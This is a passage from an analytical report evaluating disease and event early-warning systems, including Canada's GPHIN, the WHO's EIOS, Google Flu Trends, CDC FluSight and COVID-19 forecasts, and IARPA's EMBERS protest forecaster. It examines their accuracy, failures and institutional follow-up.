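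The finding does not rule out that someone could have known sooner. The analysts searched only the information available to them, and GPHIN collected very little social media. If it had followed Chinese social media closely, an analyst might have seen the leaked notice some hours earlier. Analysts also told the panel that they no longer felt as free to exchange information informally with colleagues in other countries. An archive search cannot show what those colleagues might have mentioned, and ProMED's post began with such a tip. Still, closer monitoring or informal tips would probably have gained Canada only hours, or at best a few days.

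The missing Alerts affected GPHIN's foreign subscribers most. Canadian officials learned of the outbreak from the Daily Report and, on New Year's Day, when GPHIN publishes no Daily Report, from a Special Report. The agency's president told the health minister's office and other departments that same day. Foreign subscribers received no email about the outbreak and would have had to log in to the database and search it to find out from GPHIN. Many probably heard from ProMED or HealthMap anyway, which is the benefit of having overlapping systems, but the missing email might have mattered more in a less publicised outbreak.

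The approval rule also did damage unrelated to Wuhan. The panel described its "corrosive effect" on the team, but also noted that the analysts had at times resisted changes that may have been justified.

### What happened to the warning

GPHIN's analysts only find signals, and other teams at the agency assess the risk. The panel's main criticism was that the link between the two was weak and the responsibility for assessments unclear. The agency divided assessments among teams according to the disease or the way it spreads. This division works worst when neither is known, as was the case with the pneumonia in Wuhan in late December 2019. An on-call medical officer had once handled urgent cases that belonged to no team, but the agency had dropped that arrangement.

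The problem predated COVID-19. In 2008 the auditor general, who audits the government on Parliament's behalf, called for integrated risk assessment, and the agency promised a framework by 2009. A 2018 evaluation found that the centre in charge of GPHIN did not know enough about how news of events reached senior managers. The post of chief health surveillance officer, who was supposed to coordinate surveillance across the agency, had been vacant since 2017.

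The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) describes the consequences. The Public Health Agency of Canada prepared rapid assessments of the new disease, but these "did not consider the pandemic risk", in the words of Auditor General Karen Hogan, quoted in Radio Canada International's *Public health agency was unprepared for the pandemic says auditor general* (2021). According to CTV News' *Public health agency was unprepared, led to lacking early pandemic response*, the agency's assessment tool was not designed to consider pandemic risk, so the agency kept describing the risk to Canadians as low even as cases began to grow exponentially.

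CTV's summary also suggests that an Alert would have told decision-makers which public health measures they needed, but in the passage Radio Canada International quotes, Hogan says this about the risk assessments. An Alert is a link to a news story and contains no advice about quarantines or masks. The press had blamed the missing Alert for the consequences of a poor risk assessment, which made it seem more plausible that a silenced alarm explained Canada's slow response.

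It is hard to say how much a better assessment would have achieved. In the first week of January there was little to assess. The WHO said on 5 January that information was too limited to determine the overall risk, and it advised against restrictions on travel or trade with China. By late January there was much more to assess, including Canada's first confirmed case on 25 January and the WHO's declaration of an international emergency on the 30th. Assessing how the disease might spread if it escaped control could have prompted earlier work on testing and protective equipment in February. The chief public health officer, Theresa Tam, later acknowledged that there was room to improve. The agency had 71 days between the analyst's discovery and 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic and Canada reached 100 confirmed cases, so a few more hours or days at the beginning would have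 added little.

### What has changed since 2020

Alerts resumed in August 2020, and in September the agency wrote its first procedure for issuing them. The analysts on shift discuss the event with a senior epidemiologist and explain their reasoning to the director of their office, who decides whether to issue an alert. The panel suggested that the unit's own manager might be senior enough to make that decision.

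The larger reform is a central risk assessment unit, which the agency opened in April 2022. It received temporary money from Detect, Understand and Act, a three-year, C$399.5 million programme that gave no funding to its "Act" part. By the end of March 2024 the unit had produced 94 weekly threat reports and 14 risk assessments, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Corporate Data and Surveillance Modernization Activities* (2025). Many staff told the evaluators that the reports gave them a fuller view of potential threats.

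Canada Communicable Disease Report's *Threat Assessment in Public Health* (2026) describes how the agency produces its weekly reports. Specialists submit a signal from the past week if it involves a new hazard or a change in a known one. A committee from across the agency then rates the signal as high, moderate or low on three points: how severely the hazard harms the people it affects, how likely it is to reach people in Canada, and how far Canada lacks the means to control it. The committee also gives an overall rating with its reasons, and the report goes to the agency's leaders.

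This answers the auditor general's criticism, because the committee can now rate an unknown disease. Under these rules, the Wuhan pneumonia would probably have rated high for lack of control measures on 2 January 2020, since nobody had a test or a vaccine for an unidentified infection. The committee would have had to guess the chance that it would reach Canada. The rules allow the committee to raise a rating because the data are uncertain, but don't require it, so the outcome would still have depended on the judgment of the members present.

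Two weaknesses remain. The panel had asked for a daily cycle of surveillance and assessment, but the agency built a weekly one. The agency also hasn't yet tested whether the ratings are accurate, though the developers list validation among their future plans. They settled the definitions through surveys and meetings with 26 of the agency's staff, ten of whom answered the final survey. Agreement on what "moderate" means is useful, but it doesn't show that threats rated moderate turn out to be moderate.

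The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Program (2019-2020 to 2023-2024)* (2025) reports that GPHIN has more than 1,700 users, about twice as many as before, and follows events in ten languages. The agency now calls Alerts "early-warning notifications", a more modest term, and has put GPHIN in the same division as its classified intelligence teams.

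According to the same evaluation, GPHIN spent only 54% of the C$12.8 million it received from the temporary programme in its first two years. Because the funding was temporary, the agency could offer only temporary jobs, which made it hard to attract skilled people. Some recruits also needed a security clearance that took about six months. The project to replace GPHIN's unreliable platform fell behind schedule, and the team was still weighing its options at the time of the evaluation.

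The evaluators measured whether GPHIN's notifications were on time, but not whether they were right. In 2023–24, they report, all notifications went out within the agency's time limits, up from about 90% the year before. These figures do not account for outbreaks that GPHIN never noticed. After almost thirty years, the agency could estimate precision, recall and lead time by comparing its old Alerts with the outbreaks that the WHO later confirmed. Neither the panel nor the two evaluations include such estimates.

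GPHIN's future is unclear. Its temporary funding was due to end in March 2025. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026) promises in its plan for 2026–27 to improve event-based surveillance, but the chapter on health security does not name GPHIN or mention a new platform for it. The agency also has to cut its annual spending by C$88.8 million by 2028–29, about 6% of its present budget. It expects to save money partly on administration and contracts and partly by refocusing some programmes, which it doesn't list.

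## The WHO's EIOS system and what its evaluations found

GPHIN now feeds a larger system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which the WHO has run since 2017 with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The WHO offers it for free, and by the end of 2025 about 120 countries and 30 organisations were using it, according to the WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. Few people have evaluated it, and nearly all of them work for the WHO or an agency that uses it.

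The 2010 test on H5N1 bird flu had already shown why a single platform might help. Barboza and colleagues searched seven systems for each of 29 officially reported events by name. No system had found more than 72% of them before the official report, but together the seven had found 27, including all 14 human cases. Six events turned up in only one system. Most of the public health institutes in the study's survey already routinely checked four to seven systems. But pooling the systems also combined their duplicates and false leads, a problem that EIOS has on a larger scale.

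### Categories and boards

*Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022* describes EIOS as collecting from around 15,000 public sources, including news sites, social media and scientific papers. WHO's *Collaboration*, a page about the system's development, cites tens of thousands of sources and hundreds of thousands of articles a day.

The software tags each article with the places it mentions and any matching topics from more than 600 categories, such as diseases and symptoms. EIOS staff define each category with keyword rules in many languages. The EIOS (2025) newsletter lists recent additions, including human metapneumovirus, carbon monoxide poisoning and dzud, a kind of severe weather that harms livestock. Keyword rules are fast, and users can see why an article matched, but the rules find only terms that someone has listed. A new disease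 has no name yet, so the rules can catch it only through its symptoms or phrases like "unknown cause".

EIOS users read only the part of the stream that they select by source, category, place and language. They save each selection as a "board", which works like a personal news feed. Two agencies using EIOS may therefore read almost entirely different articles, so any score for EIOS applies only to one board and the people reading it.

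EIOS boards also depend on outside sources for their reports. ProMED, one of the first organisations outside China to notice the Wuhan outbreak, moved to paid subscriptions in 2025, and its new reports no longer appear in EIOS.

### What version 2.0 added

The WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) Strategy 2024–2026* attributes "fragmented and slow technology developments" to the initiative's rapid expansion. The WHO rebuilt EIOS, released version 2.0 to users at the end of September 2025 and officially launched it on 13 October.

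The new version can handle more sources and users, has an interface in several languages and lets teams in different countries follow an event together. It can also transcribe and translate radio broadcasts automatically, which could help a great deal in places where local news seldom reaches the internet.

WHO (2025) also announced "latest AI-powered tools" for analysis and signal detection, without naming any. The development page, however, describes a first release centred on the interface, with advanced AI features to follow. These include search by meaning as well as by keyword, and automatic alerts when something unusual appears in the data. The main published evaluations of EIOS all use data from before version 2.0.

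### Fifty-six sources or a thousand

The most careful evaluation comes from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute. A team of six officers there looks for foreign health threats that could affect Germany. In January 2023 the team made EIOS its main media monitoring tool and built a board from 56 sources that officers had previously checked by hand. In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these sources were enough.

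For ten working days in July 2023, the officer on duty read the team's board each morning as usual, along with restricted sources such as the EU's warning system for governments. An evaluator from outside the team read a much larger reference board of sources that EIOS labels as medical, official, scientific or non-governmental. An item counted as a signal if it met any of the four criteria GPHIN's analysts use for Alerts, or if it was attracting heavy media interest in Germany. The officer verified each signal, and the whole team met daily to decide which to report. The team reported 20.

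| | Team's board | Reference board |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 56 | over 1,000 |
| Articles in ten working days | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured by the day of screening (of 20) | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.45 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | 2,222 |

The larger board captured one more signal and picked up signals a median of half a day earlier. It also contained 31 times as many articles (the paper gives 35, but its counts work out to 31). Even at five seconds each, reading the extra 34,408 headlines would have taken almost 48 hours, or nearly five hours of every working day. The half day gained was also small compared with the median of two days the team took to include a captured signal in a report.

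The other four signals reached the team through restricted official channels. Three of them appeared on the boards later.

The recall figures are less certain than the workload figures. With only 20 signals, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 88% for the small board and from 58% to 92% for the large one, so the test can't show which board has better recall. The researchers also counted a signal as captured if any article on the board mentioned it, whether or not a reader noticed. Someone reading 3,500 articles a day would surely have missed some, so the count overstates how useful the large board was. On the other hand, the 20 signals came from the team's own reports, so a threat that appeared only on the large board might never have been counted. The large board's filter also seems to have left out general newspapers, which had carried the first reports from Wuhan.

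A check of the 56 sources found that only 35 were active in December 2023. EIOS marked five as inactive, but another 16 were supplying no articles while EIOS still listed them as working. An officer would have had no reason to notice, because a broken feed looks the same as a source with nothing to report. The researchers also identified seven sources on the large board that were worth adding to the small one, which would take far less work than reading all thousand.

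### How many signals led to action

Nobody counted this, and the nearest measure is whether a signal reached the weekly teleconference where the institute, the health authorities of the German states and the armed forces discuss infectious disease. Between February and August 2023 the team reported 223 signals, of which 108 were new events and the rest updates. Twenty-seven of the 223, or 12%, reached the teleconference. The low share is not necessarily a bad sign, because most foreign outbreaks require nothing from a German state. But nine of the 36 foreign signals discussed there did not come from the team.

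The researchers also asked the six officers whether signals from EIOS lead to public health action. Two agreed, two disagreed and two did neither. The officers understood "action" differently, and some counted telling the right people as action while others meant what those people did next.

Five of the six officers agreed that using EIOS allows early detection, but they were rating a tool they used every day. Officers had also influenced what was measured. Of twelve qualities considered, the researchers kept the seven that current and recent officers rated most relevant. The qualities left out included the share of articles that were hoaxes and how evenly the signals covered the world.

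### Twenty days ahead of the WHO

The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency ran a longer trial, with eight trained staff and a board that combined selected sources and categories. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) reports that the board gathered 99,945 articles between June and October 2023. Staff picked out 2,844 signals and, after checking them, recorded 425 events that might threaten South Korea. That is about four events per 1,000 articles, though the figure is hard to compare with the German one because each agency judged relevance for its own country. The 425 also include repeated entries for continuing outbreaks. Dengue fever accounted for 111 of them, partly because Taiwan published regular updates on a single epidemic.

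The agency recorded eight events before the WHO posted them on its site for governments or in its public outbreak news. The lead averaged 20 days and ranged from 5 days for bird flu in China to 41 days for dengue in Chad. GPHIN supplied three of the news articles that led to these detections.

This average covers only the eight events, out of 20, on which the agency was ahead. The agency first learned of seven others from the WHO, six of which involved animal flu viruses. If those seven count as a lead of zero, the average falls to about 11 days. The WHO posted the remaining five, but the agency did not treat them as threats, which may have been sound judgement about risks to South Korea.

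The date the WHO posts an event is also a poor baseline for measuring speed. The WHO's analysts use EIOS too, so they may have seen the same articles and spent the interval asking the government concerned for verification. Three of the eight events were dengue outbreaks, which many countries have every year, and there is no obvious day on which a bad season becomes an international event. The 20 days therefore partly measure how long official publication takes, though they do show that a national agency need not wait for it. The Korean agency shared 96 of its 425 events outside the agency, 37 of them through travel advice, but the study did not cover what anyone did as a result.

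### Africa and the Americas

An evaluation of the WHO's African region by Williams and colleagues, published in *BMC Public Health* in 2025, covers a much longer period. According to the summary in *Building the future of public health intelligence* (Medialdea Carrera, El Sabri and colleagues, 2025), nearly half of the public health events reported in the region between 2018 and 2023 were detected through EIOS before anyone officially notified the WHO. Several of the evaluators were WHO staff, but the finding is plausible because governments can be slow to report.

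However, EIOS itself influences the list of reported events. In a testimonial on the WHO's website, Paolo Tizzani of the World Organisation for Animal Health credits information from EIOS with roughly 10 to 15% of all official reports of exceptional animal disease events. If he is right, this is one of the system's most concrete benefits, since those reports might otherwise never have been made. But if outbreaks that EIOS picks up are more likely to end up on the official list than those it misses, the system's recall will look better than it is.

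PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, came closest to examining what difference EIOS makes. It looked at 17 countries whose staff it had trained between 2019 and 2023. In the first year after training, governments were the first to detect and report 85% of events, up from 68% before (PAHO, 2025). The share rose in countries that used EIOS at least occasionally and fell in those that used it rarely or never.

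That pattern is encouraging, but the countries chose how much to use EIOS. A ministry that was hiring staff and taking surveillance more seriously would probably have used it more, and would probably have reported sooner even without it. The groups are also tiny. PAHO's percentages imply four frequent users and three moderate ones, and the moderate group alone rose from 35% to 75%. Occasional users cut their reporting time from 13 days to 7 and frequent users only from 14 to 11, whereas one would expect frequent users to gain more if EIOS were responsible.

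None of these evaluations measured the time from the start of an outbreak to its detection, which the WHO now wants to shorten. In October 2026 the WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which runs EIOS, set a goal that by 2030 every country should detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours of its emergence. That is much faster than recent detection by Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, which detected 41% of events within seven days of their start in 2022, up from 16% in 2020, according to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*. The agency began a response within seven days of notification for 14 of the 63 high-risk and very high-risk human events in 2022.

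### Can language models do the reading?

The German trade-off depends on a person looking at every article. If software could read all 35,546 and pass on only the promising ones, the thousand-source board would take very little of officers' time. To beat the small board at the same workload, the software would have to discard 97% of the articles and still keep all 16 signals.

Published tests of language models cover related tasks. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on picking out scientific papers that describe outbreaks. For Zika, 58% of the papers it flagged were relevant, and it found 71% of the relevant papers. At that rate it would keep about 11 of the 16 German signals, fewer than the small board captured. This estimate is probably too low, because stronger models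 are available and the software would have several chances to catch a signal that appears in several articles. But a much smaller share of the flagged items would be relevant on a real news feed, where relevant items are far rarer than in a collection of papers about Zika.

*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) is closer to the task because it tested models on sorting news about mpox into relevant and irrelevant articles. It also tested them on identifying how articles framed the epidemic. Across the whole study, generative models consistently did worse than human coders and sometimes worse than smaller language models. The coding instructions were to lean towards exclusion when relevance was unclear. This makes sense for a study of how newspapers cover an epidemic, but an early warning system would need to lean towards inclusion, because the first report of an unfamiliar illness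 is almost always unclear.

*Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (2024) tested language models on extracting facts from the WHO's own outbreak notices. The WHO had already decided that those events mattered, so the test is only weak evidence of whether a model could have picked them out of the news.

Some users have gone ahead without such evidence. The WHO's African office has built a browser extension that uses an AI classifier to highlight likely alerts inside EIOS. The September 2025 EIOS newsletter credits the extension with faster and more accurate detection but gives no figures.

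The WHO and the Robert Koch Institute are also developing a relevance score that users will be able to filter their feeds by. Software will learn to score articles from examples that analysts have marked. The score should work well for diseases that officers have flagged many times, and it is most likely to fail on a threat unlike any in the examples. If officers hide low-scoring articles, they may not notice such a failure, just as the German team could easily overlook 16 silent sources on its own board.

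## Google Flu Trends and the CDC's epidemic forecasts

It is hard to say how well GPHIN and EIOS detect unexpected outbreaks. Flu warnings are easier to judge because flu returns to the United States every winter, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes a figure for it every week. Researchers can score any estimate against that long, regular record. Google Flu Trends, the best-known attempt to estimate the CDC's figures before they were published, failed badly twice.

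### From search queries to doctor visits

The CDC tracks flu by the share of visits to a network of doctors that involve flu-like illness, and it reports this figure one to two weeks late. Google's engineers expected people with flu to search the web for symptoms and remedies, and Google could count those searches within a day. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated the current level of flu before the CDC could report it, but did not forecast future levels.

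The engineers started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007. They tested each query alone, in each of nine regions, to see how closely its weekly popularity followed flu visits. Then they ranked the queries and combined them from the top of the list down. The fit to data they had held back was best with 45 queries. The final model was a single equation:

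ln(I ÷ (1 − I)) = α × ln(Q ÷ (1 − Q)) + error

Here, I is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness in a given week, Q is the share of all searches that used one of the chosen queries, and α is a multiplier that the engineers estimated once and applied to every region. The logarithms keep the estimate between 0 and 100%. The equation assumes that a given share of searches always corresponds to the same share of visits, regardless of the season or how people use the search engine.

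The engineers tested the model on 42 weeks of data, ending in May 2008, that they had set aside. Across the nine regions, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The engineers also sent early estimates to the CDC every week during the winter of 2007–08, so part of the test was live.

This was a better test than most warning software gets, but it covered only one ordinary flu winter. Correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together, so a model that always reported exactly double the true figure would still score 1. The engineers also didn't compare their model with the simplest alternative, extending the CDC's latest figures forward by a week or two.

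### A missed pandemic and two inflated winters

H1N1 "swine flu" reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), by Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC, found that Google's model had a correlation of only 0.29 with the CDC's figures during the first wave, from March to August. That figure excludes the two weeks of heaviest press coverage. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013), by Olson, Konty and colleagues, measured how much illness the model missed. At the spring peak, 2.7% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, but Google's estimate was 1.5%. Over the whole wave, the model picked up about 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level.

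Cook and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model had performed well during the pandemic. They relied on its correlation of 0.91 for March to December, but that figure mostly reflects the much larger autumn wave, and health officials would have needed the warning in the spring.

Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original set. The new model matched the first wave closely, with a correlation of 0.95. But the engineers had trained it on that wave, so the match is no evidence that it would have detected the pandemic in time.

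The new model then erred in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to the start of September 2013. For the 2012–13 season, it estimated a peak of 10.6% of doctor visits, when the true figure was 6.1%, and placed the peak three weeks too late. Olson and colleagues also compared when each season began, defined as the first of several consecutive weeks above the normal range. In both 2011–12 and 2012–13, Google's estimates put the start eight weeks before the CDC's did. Since the model was supposed to measure current illness, this was a false alarm and not a longer lead time.

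Both models fitted the data used to build them better than live data. The original explained 91% of the weekly variation in the national figures during the years the engineers used to build it, and 64% once it was running live. The replacement explained 94% and 73%, respectively.

### Why the estimates went wrong

One cause was the number of candidate queries. The engineers chose from 50 million queries using 1,152 data points, which were not fully independent because they came from nine regions over the same four winters. With so many candidates, some will follow the flu by coincidence. Searches for high school basketball ranked among the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with flu season. The engineers excluded these searches, but other terms that merely follow the calendar were harder to recognise. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 critique in *Science*, described the first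 model as part flu detector and part winter detector, which helps explain why it missed a pandemic that began in spring.

People also changed what they searched for. Queries about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis made up nearly half of the search volume in the original model. In 2009 people searched for those terms less than the CDC's figures would have predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the figures closely. The engineers' data contained no pandemic, so they could not have foreseen this.

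The overestimates after 2011 probably had more to do with changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could have led people to make more flu-related searches even if no more of them were ill. The critique found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from the flu, closely tracked the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders had to guess at them with a public tool.

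Many people at the time blamed the press for the model's errors, because alarming flu coverage in the winter of 2012–13 may have led healthy people to search for flu on Google. The critics replied that a single scare could not explain two years of overestimates, and that the same model had worked during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and during swine flu. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weak because Google had trained the model on data that covered both scares.

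### Old official data did better

A simple model that used only the CDC's own figures from earlier weeks, adjusted for the time of year, beat Google Flu Trends. The critique gives average errors for a period that none of the models had been fitted to:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Even CDC figures that were three weeks old predicted the current level of flu better than Google did.

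Combining Google's estimates with the CDC figures gave about half the error of Google's estimates alone and a quarter less than the CDC figures alone, so the search data did contain useful information. The combination worked because an estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next. Anyone who compared the estimates with the CDC's reports as they came in could have corrected for much of the error. Google recalibrated the model for 2013–14, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes, and stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to the review *Social media*.

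### How the CDC combines forecasts

The CDC has run a flu forecasting contest, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season, skipping only 2020–21. Teams from universities, companies and government submit forecasts every week for the country and for each state. They originally forecast doctor visits, and since 2021–22 they have forecast hospital admissions, up to three or four weeks ahead. Each forecast is a set of values, such as the number that the team thinks admissions have a 90% chance of staying at or below.

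The CDC combines these forecasts into an "ensemble" by taking the median of all the teams' values at each level of probability. If five teams' middle estimates were 8,000, 9,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 30,000 admissions, the ensemble's would be 10,000, and the 30,000 estimate would have no more influence than the 12,000 one.

To score the forecasts, the CDC compares them with a baseline that assumes next week will be the same as last week, with a range based on how much the numbers have changed in the past. The measure is the weighted interval score. It adds the width of a forecast's ranges to a penalty whenever the true number falls outside them, so a team can't do well by giving ranges that are always very wide or always very narrow. Lower is better. The table uses national results from Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic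 ensemble forecasts*:

| Season | Ensemble's score | Baseline's score | Improvement | How often the ensemble's 95% range held the true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | 30% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | 26% | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | 44% | 92% |

The improvement in 2024–25 was large partly because the baseline performed poorly. It assumes no change, and admissions rose and fell several times that winter.

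Individual teams often fail this comparison. In 2021–22, only six of 23 models beat the baseline, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024). It is also hard to tell in advance which teams will do well. Frutos and colleagues tested six ways of giving more weight to teams with good recent scores, and none was reliably better than the plain median. In 2022–23, weighted averages of the national forecasts scored more than twice as badly as the median, but two years later most of them beat it comfortably. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* that the ensemble ranked among the top forecasts in each of ten seasons, while no type of model was consistently best.

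### Why the CDC withdrew its COVID-19 case forecasts

In April 2020 the CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts in the same way. The CDC began posting the ensemble's forecasts of COVID-19 cases in August 2020 and stopped in December 2021.

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored 9.7 million case forecasts. On average, the ensemble did better than a baseline that assumed no change, and it did so in every phase of the epidemic. Only seven of 22 models, including the ensemble, beat that baseline for states and territories. The researchers' criticism is more credible because several of them worked for the CDC or the hub and were reporting on their own project.

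The forecasts' ranges were far too narrow when cases were changing fast. A 95% range should contain the true number 95% of the time. In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the ranges contained it less than half the time across the states, even for forecasts one week ahead. The same thing happened as the Delta and Omicron variants spread. In the last set of forecasts the CDC posted, the true number fell outside the range in most places at every forecast horizon, and the scores were the worst since the forecasts began.

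The teams tended to underestimate cases during rises and overestimate them during declines. Forecasts of a further increase were most common at the peak, just before cases fell. During rises and declines, most teams even did worse than a baseline that predicted no change. The baseline missed the direction of change, but its wider ranges made its forecasts less overconfident.

Case counts are hard to forecast because few other signs of a new wave appear earlier. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were more accurate, since people who die of the disease have usually appeared in the case counts weeks before. But by the time deaths rise, officials have lost much of their time to act. Internet searches, insurance claims and online surveys have improved case forecasts only modestly.

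The CDC had a good argument for keeping the forecasts online. Without them, many people would assume that next week will look like this week, which was a less accurate method on average. But accuracy during surges mattered more than average accuracy. A hospital that planned for the top of a 95% range would have been short of beds during surges, and its managers could not have known from the forecast that it was less reliable in those weeks. Wider ranges would have better reflected the uncertainty, though a range wide enough to cover Omicron would have been of little use in planning.

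The CDC was able to withdraw the forecasts because their stated accuracy could be checked and it was checking them every week. Google's estimates were too high for about eighteen months before the problem became widely known, although the CDC's figures for comparison were public. Even with weekly checks, the CDC withdrew its forecasts only after several failures, thirteen months after the first clear one. It also withdrew only the forecasts that had failed, which is easier than abandoning a whole programme. An agency could act faster by deciding in advance how many weeks of poor coverage would lead it to withdraw a forecast.

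### Flu forecasts in 2026

The forecasts are still weak at turning points. The CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) evaluates 39 models. The ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 that beat the baseline in every state, but even its 95% range missed the jump in admissions in late December 2025 and the drop in mid-January. The CDC also published the season's first forecasts late, on 12 December, after admissions had begun to rise in mid-November and about two weeks before the national peak.

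In October 2026 the CDC opened a website that it says can identify flu peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous methods for states, and up to a week and a half earlier for communities. This would address the main failing of the earlier forecasts. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) gives no figures on how often the method falsely identifies a peak, and this winter will be its first real test.

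The method relies on estimates like those published by the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, the CDC's forecasting unit. Its staff use daily emergency department visits to estimate Rt, the number of people each infected person infects. If Rt is above 1, infections are growing. The CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024, updated October 2026) warns that these trends show only whether infections are rising or falling. Hospitals can still be full while infections are falling. The centre also publishes ensemble forecasts for COVID-19 and for RSV, another common respiratory virus.

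The CDC is also funding a team led from the University of Texas at Austin to set up a flu forecasting centre, one of six new centres in a CDC network, under a five-year agreement (Yarbrough 2026, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*). The team plans to add new sources of data and to explore using AI to find patterns that existing models miss.

The future of the CDC's own forecasting unit is less certain. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports that the agency as a whole cut 30% of its workforce and has been slow to rehire. The president's budget request for 2027 would also merge the unit's separate funding line into a programme for modernising health data. The CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* gives $280 million for the combined programme, $65 million more than the comparable total for 2026, but does not show how much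 would go to forecasting.

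## EMBERS, IARPA's automated forecaster of protests

The CDC can score its flu forecasts because it tracks hospital admissions every week. No official body keeps a similar count of protests, so when US intelligence officials wanted to test software that forecasts unrest, they had to pay for a count as well.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and funds research for the intelligence agencies, funded both. ODNI's *IARPA Announces New Research Program* (2011) introduced Open Source Indicators (OSI), a programme to help analysts anticipate events such as political crises, mass violence and epidemics. "Open source" here means data anyone can obtain, such as tweets, news stories and exchange rates. The programme ran from April 2012 to April 2015, according to IARPA's one-page summary, *Open Source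 Indicators (OSI)*.

HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and a team led by Virginia Tech competed to "beat the news", as IARPA put it. Virginia Tech's system, EMBERS, won in March 2014. *Network Science*, a page from the Discovery Analytics Center, the university laboratory that ran the project, puts the contract at more than $22 million.

EMBERS also forecast elections and disease outbreaks, but its developers considered protests the hardest task. They started with ten Latin American countries, where protests happen every day, newspapers cover them well and many people use social media. Forecasting protests in a country with a censored press would have been much harder. Earlier systems such as ICEWS, a Pentagon project, typically forecast crises by country and month, while EMBERS forecast protests by city and day.

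### From a tweet to an alert

EMBERS processed its data in four stages. The first, ingestion, collected between 200 and 2,000 messages a second from Twitter, Facebook event pages, news sites, blogs and less obvious sources, such as cancelled restaurant bookings and use of Tor, software that hides a person's location online. (Google Flu Trends was an input for the disease forecasts.)

The second stage, enrichment, identified the language of each message and the time and place it referred to. If someone tweeted "we'll get together on Friday" on 10 June 2014, the software recorded the date of the gathering as 13 June. Places were harder to identify because a news story often mentions several. One Venezuelan article about a student march named a highway, two suburbs and a mayor, and the software used these clues to place the march in Caracas, with a confidence of only 42%.

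In the third stage, five models searched the enriched data separately, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe:

| Model | How it produced an alert |
|---|---|
| Planned protest | Found phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date |
| Volume-based | Estimated the chance of a protest from daily counts of protest-related words, databases of political events, exchange rates and Tor use |
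| Dynamic query expansion | Started from words like "march", added other words common in the same tweets, and looked for clusters of such tweets in one area |
| Cascades | Measured how a topic spread from Twitter users to their followers, and estimated the chance of a protest about it the next day |
| Baseline | Repeated any combination of place, cause, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice in the previous three months |

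The query expansion model could detect grievances that nobody had thought to list. In Venezuela in 2014, it found protests over a toilet paper shortage.

The last stage merged the results and emailed out about 40 alerts a day in early 2014. A "fusion and suppression" engine discarded duplicates and filled in missing details with the values most common in past protests. It also estimated how well each alert would score and dropped those below a threshold. If an alert named an unlikely combination of city, cause and group, the engine replaced the city with a nearby one where such protests had been more common. This probably improved the average score, but it made the system less likely to send the alerts an analyst would most want, those about a protest in a town that had never had one.

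### Scoring one alert

About a dozen people at MITRE, which scored the forecasts, matched the alerts to MITRE's monthly list of protests reported in newspapers, according to Goodman's *Newsweek* article *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* (2015). An alert could match an event only if both were in the same country, their dates were within seven days of each other, and EMBERS had sent the alert before the first newspaper report. A stricter version of this rule also required the two places to be within 300 km of each other.

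Every possible match between an alert and an event earned up to one point each for date, place, type of event and the group protesting. Scoring software then matched alerts with events one to one to get the highest total score. Unmatched alerts lowered precision, and unmatched events lowered recall.

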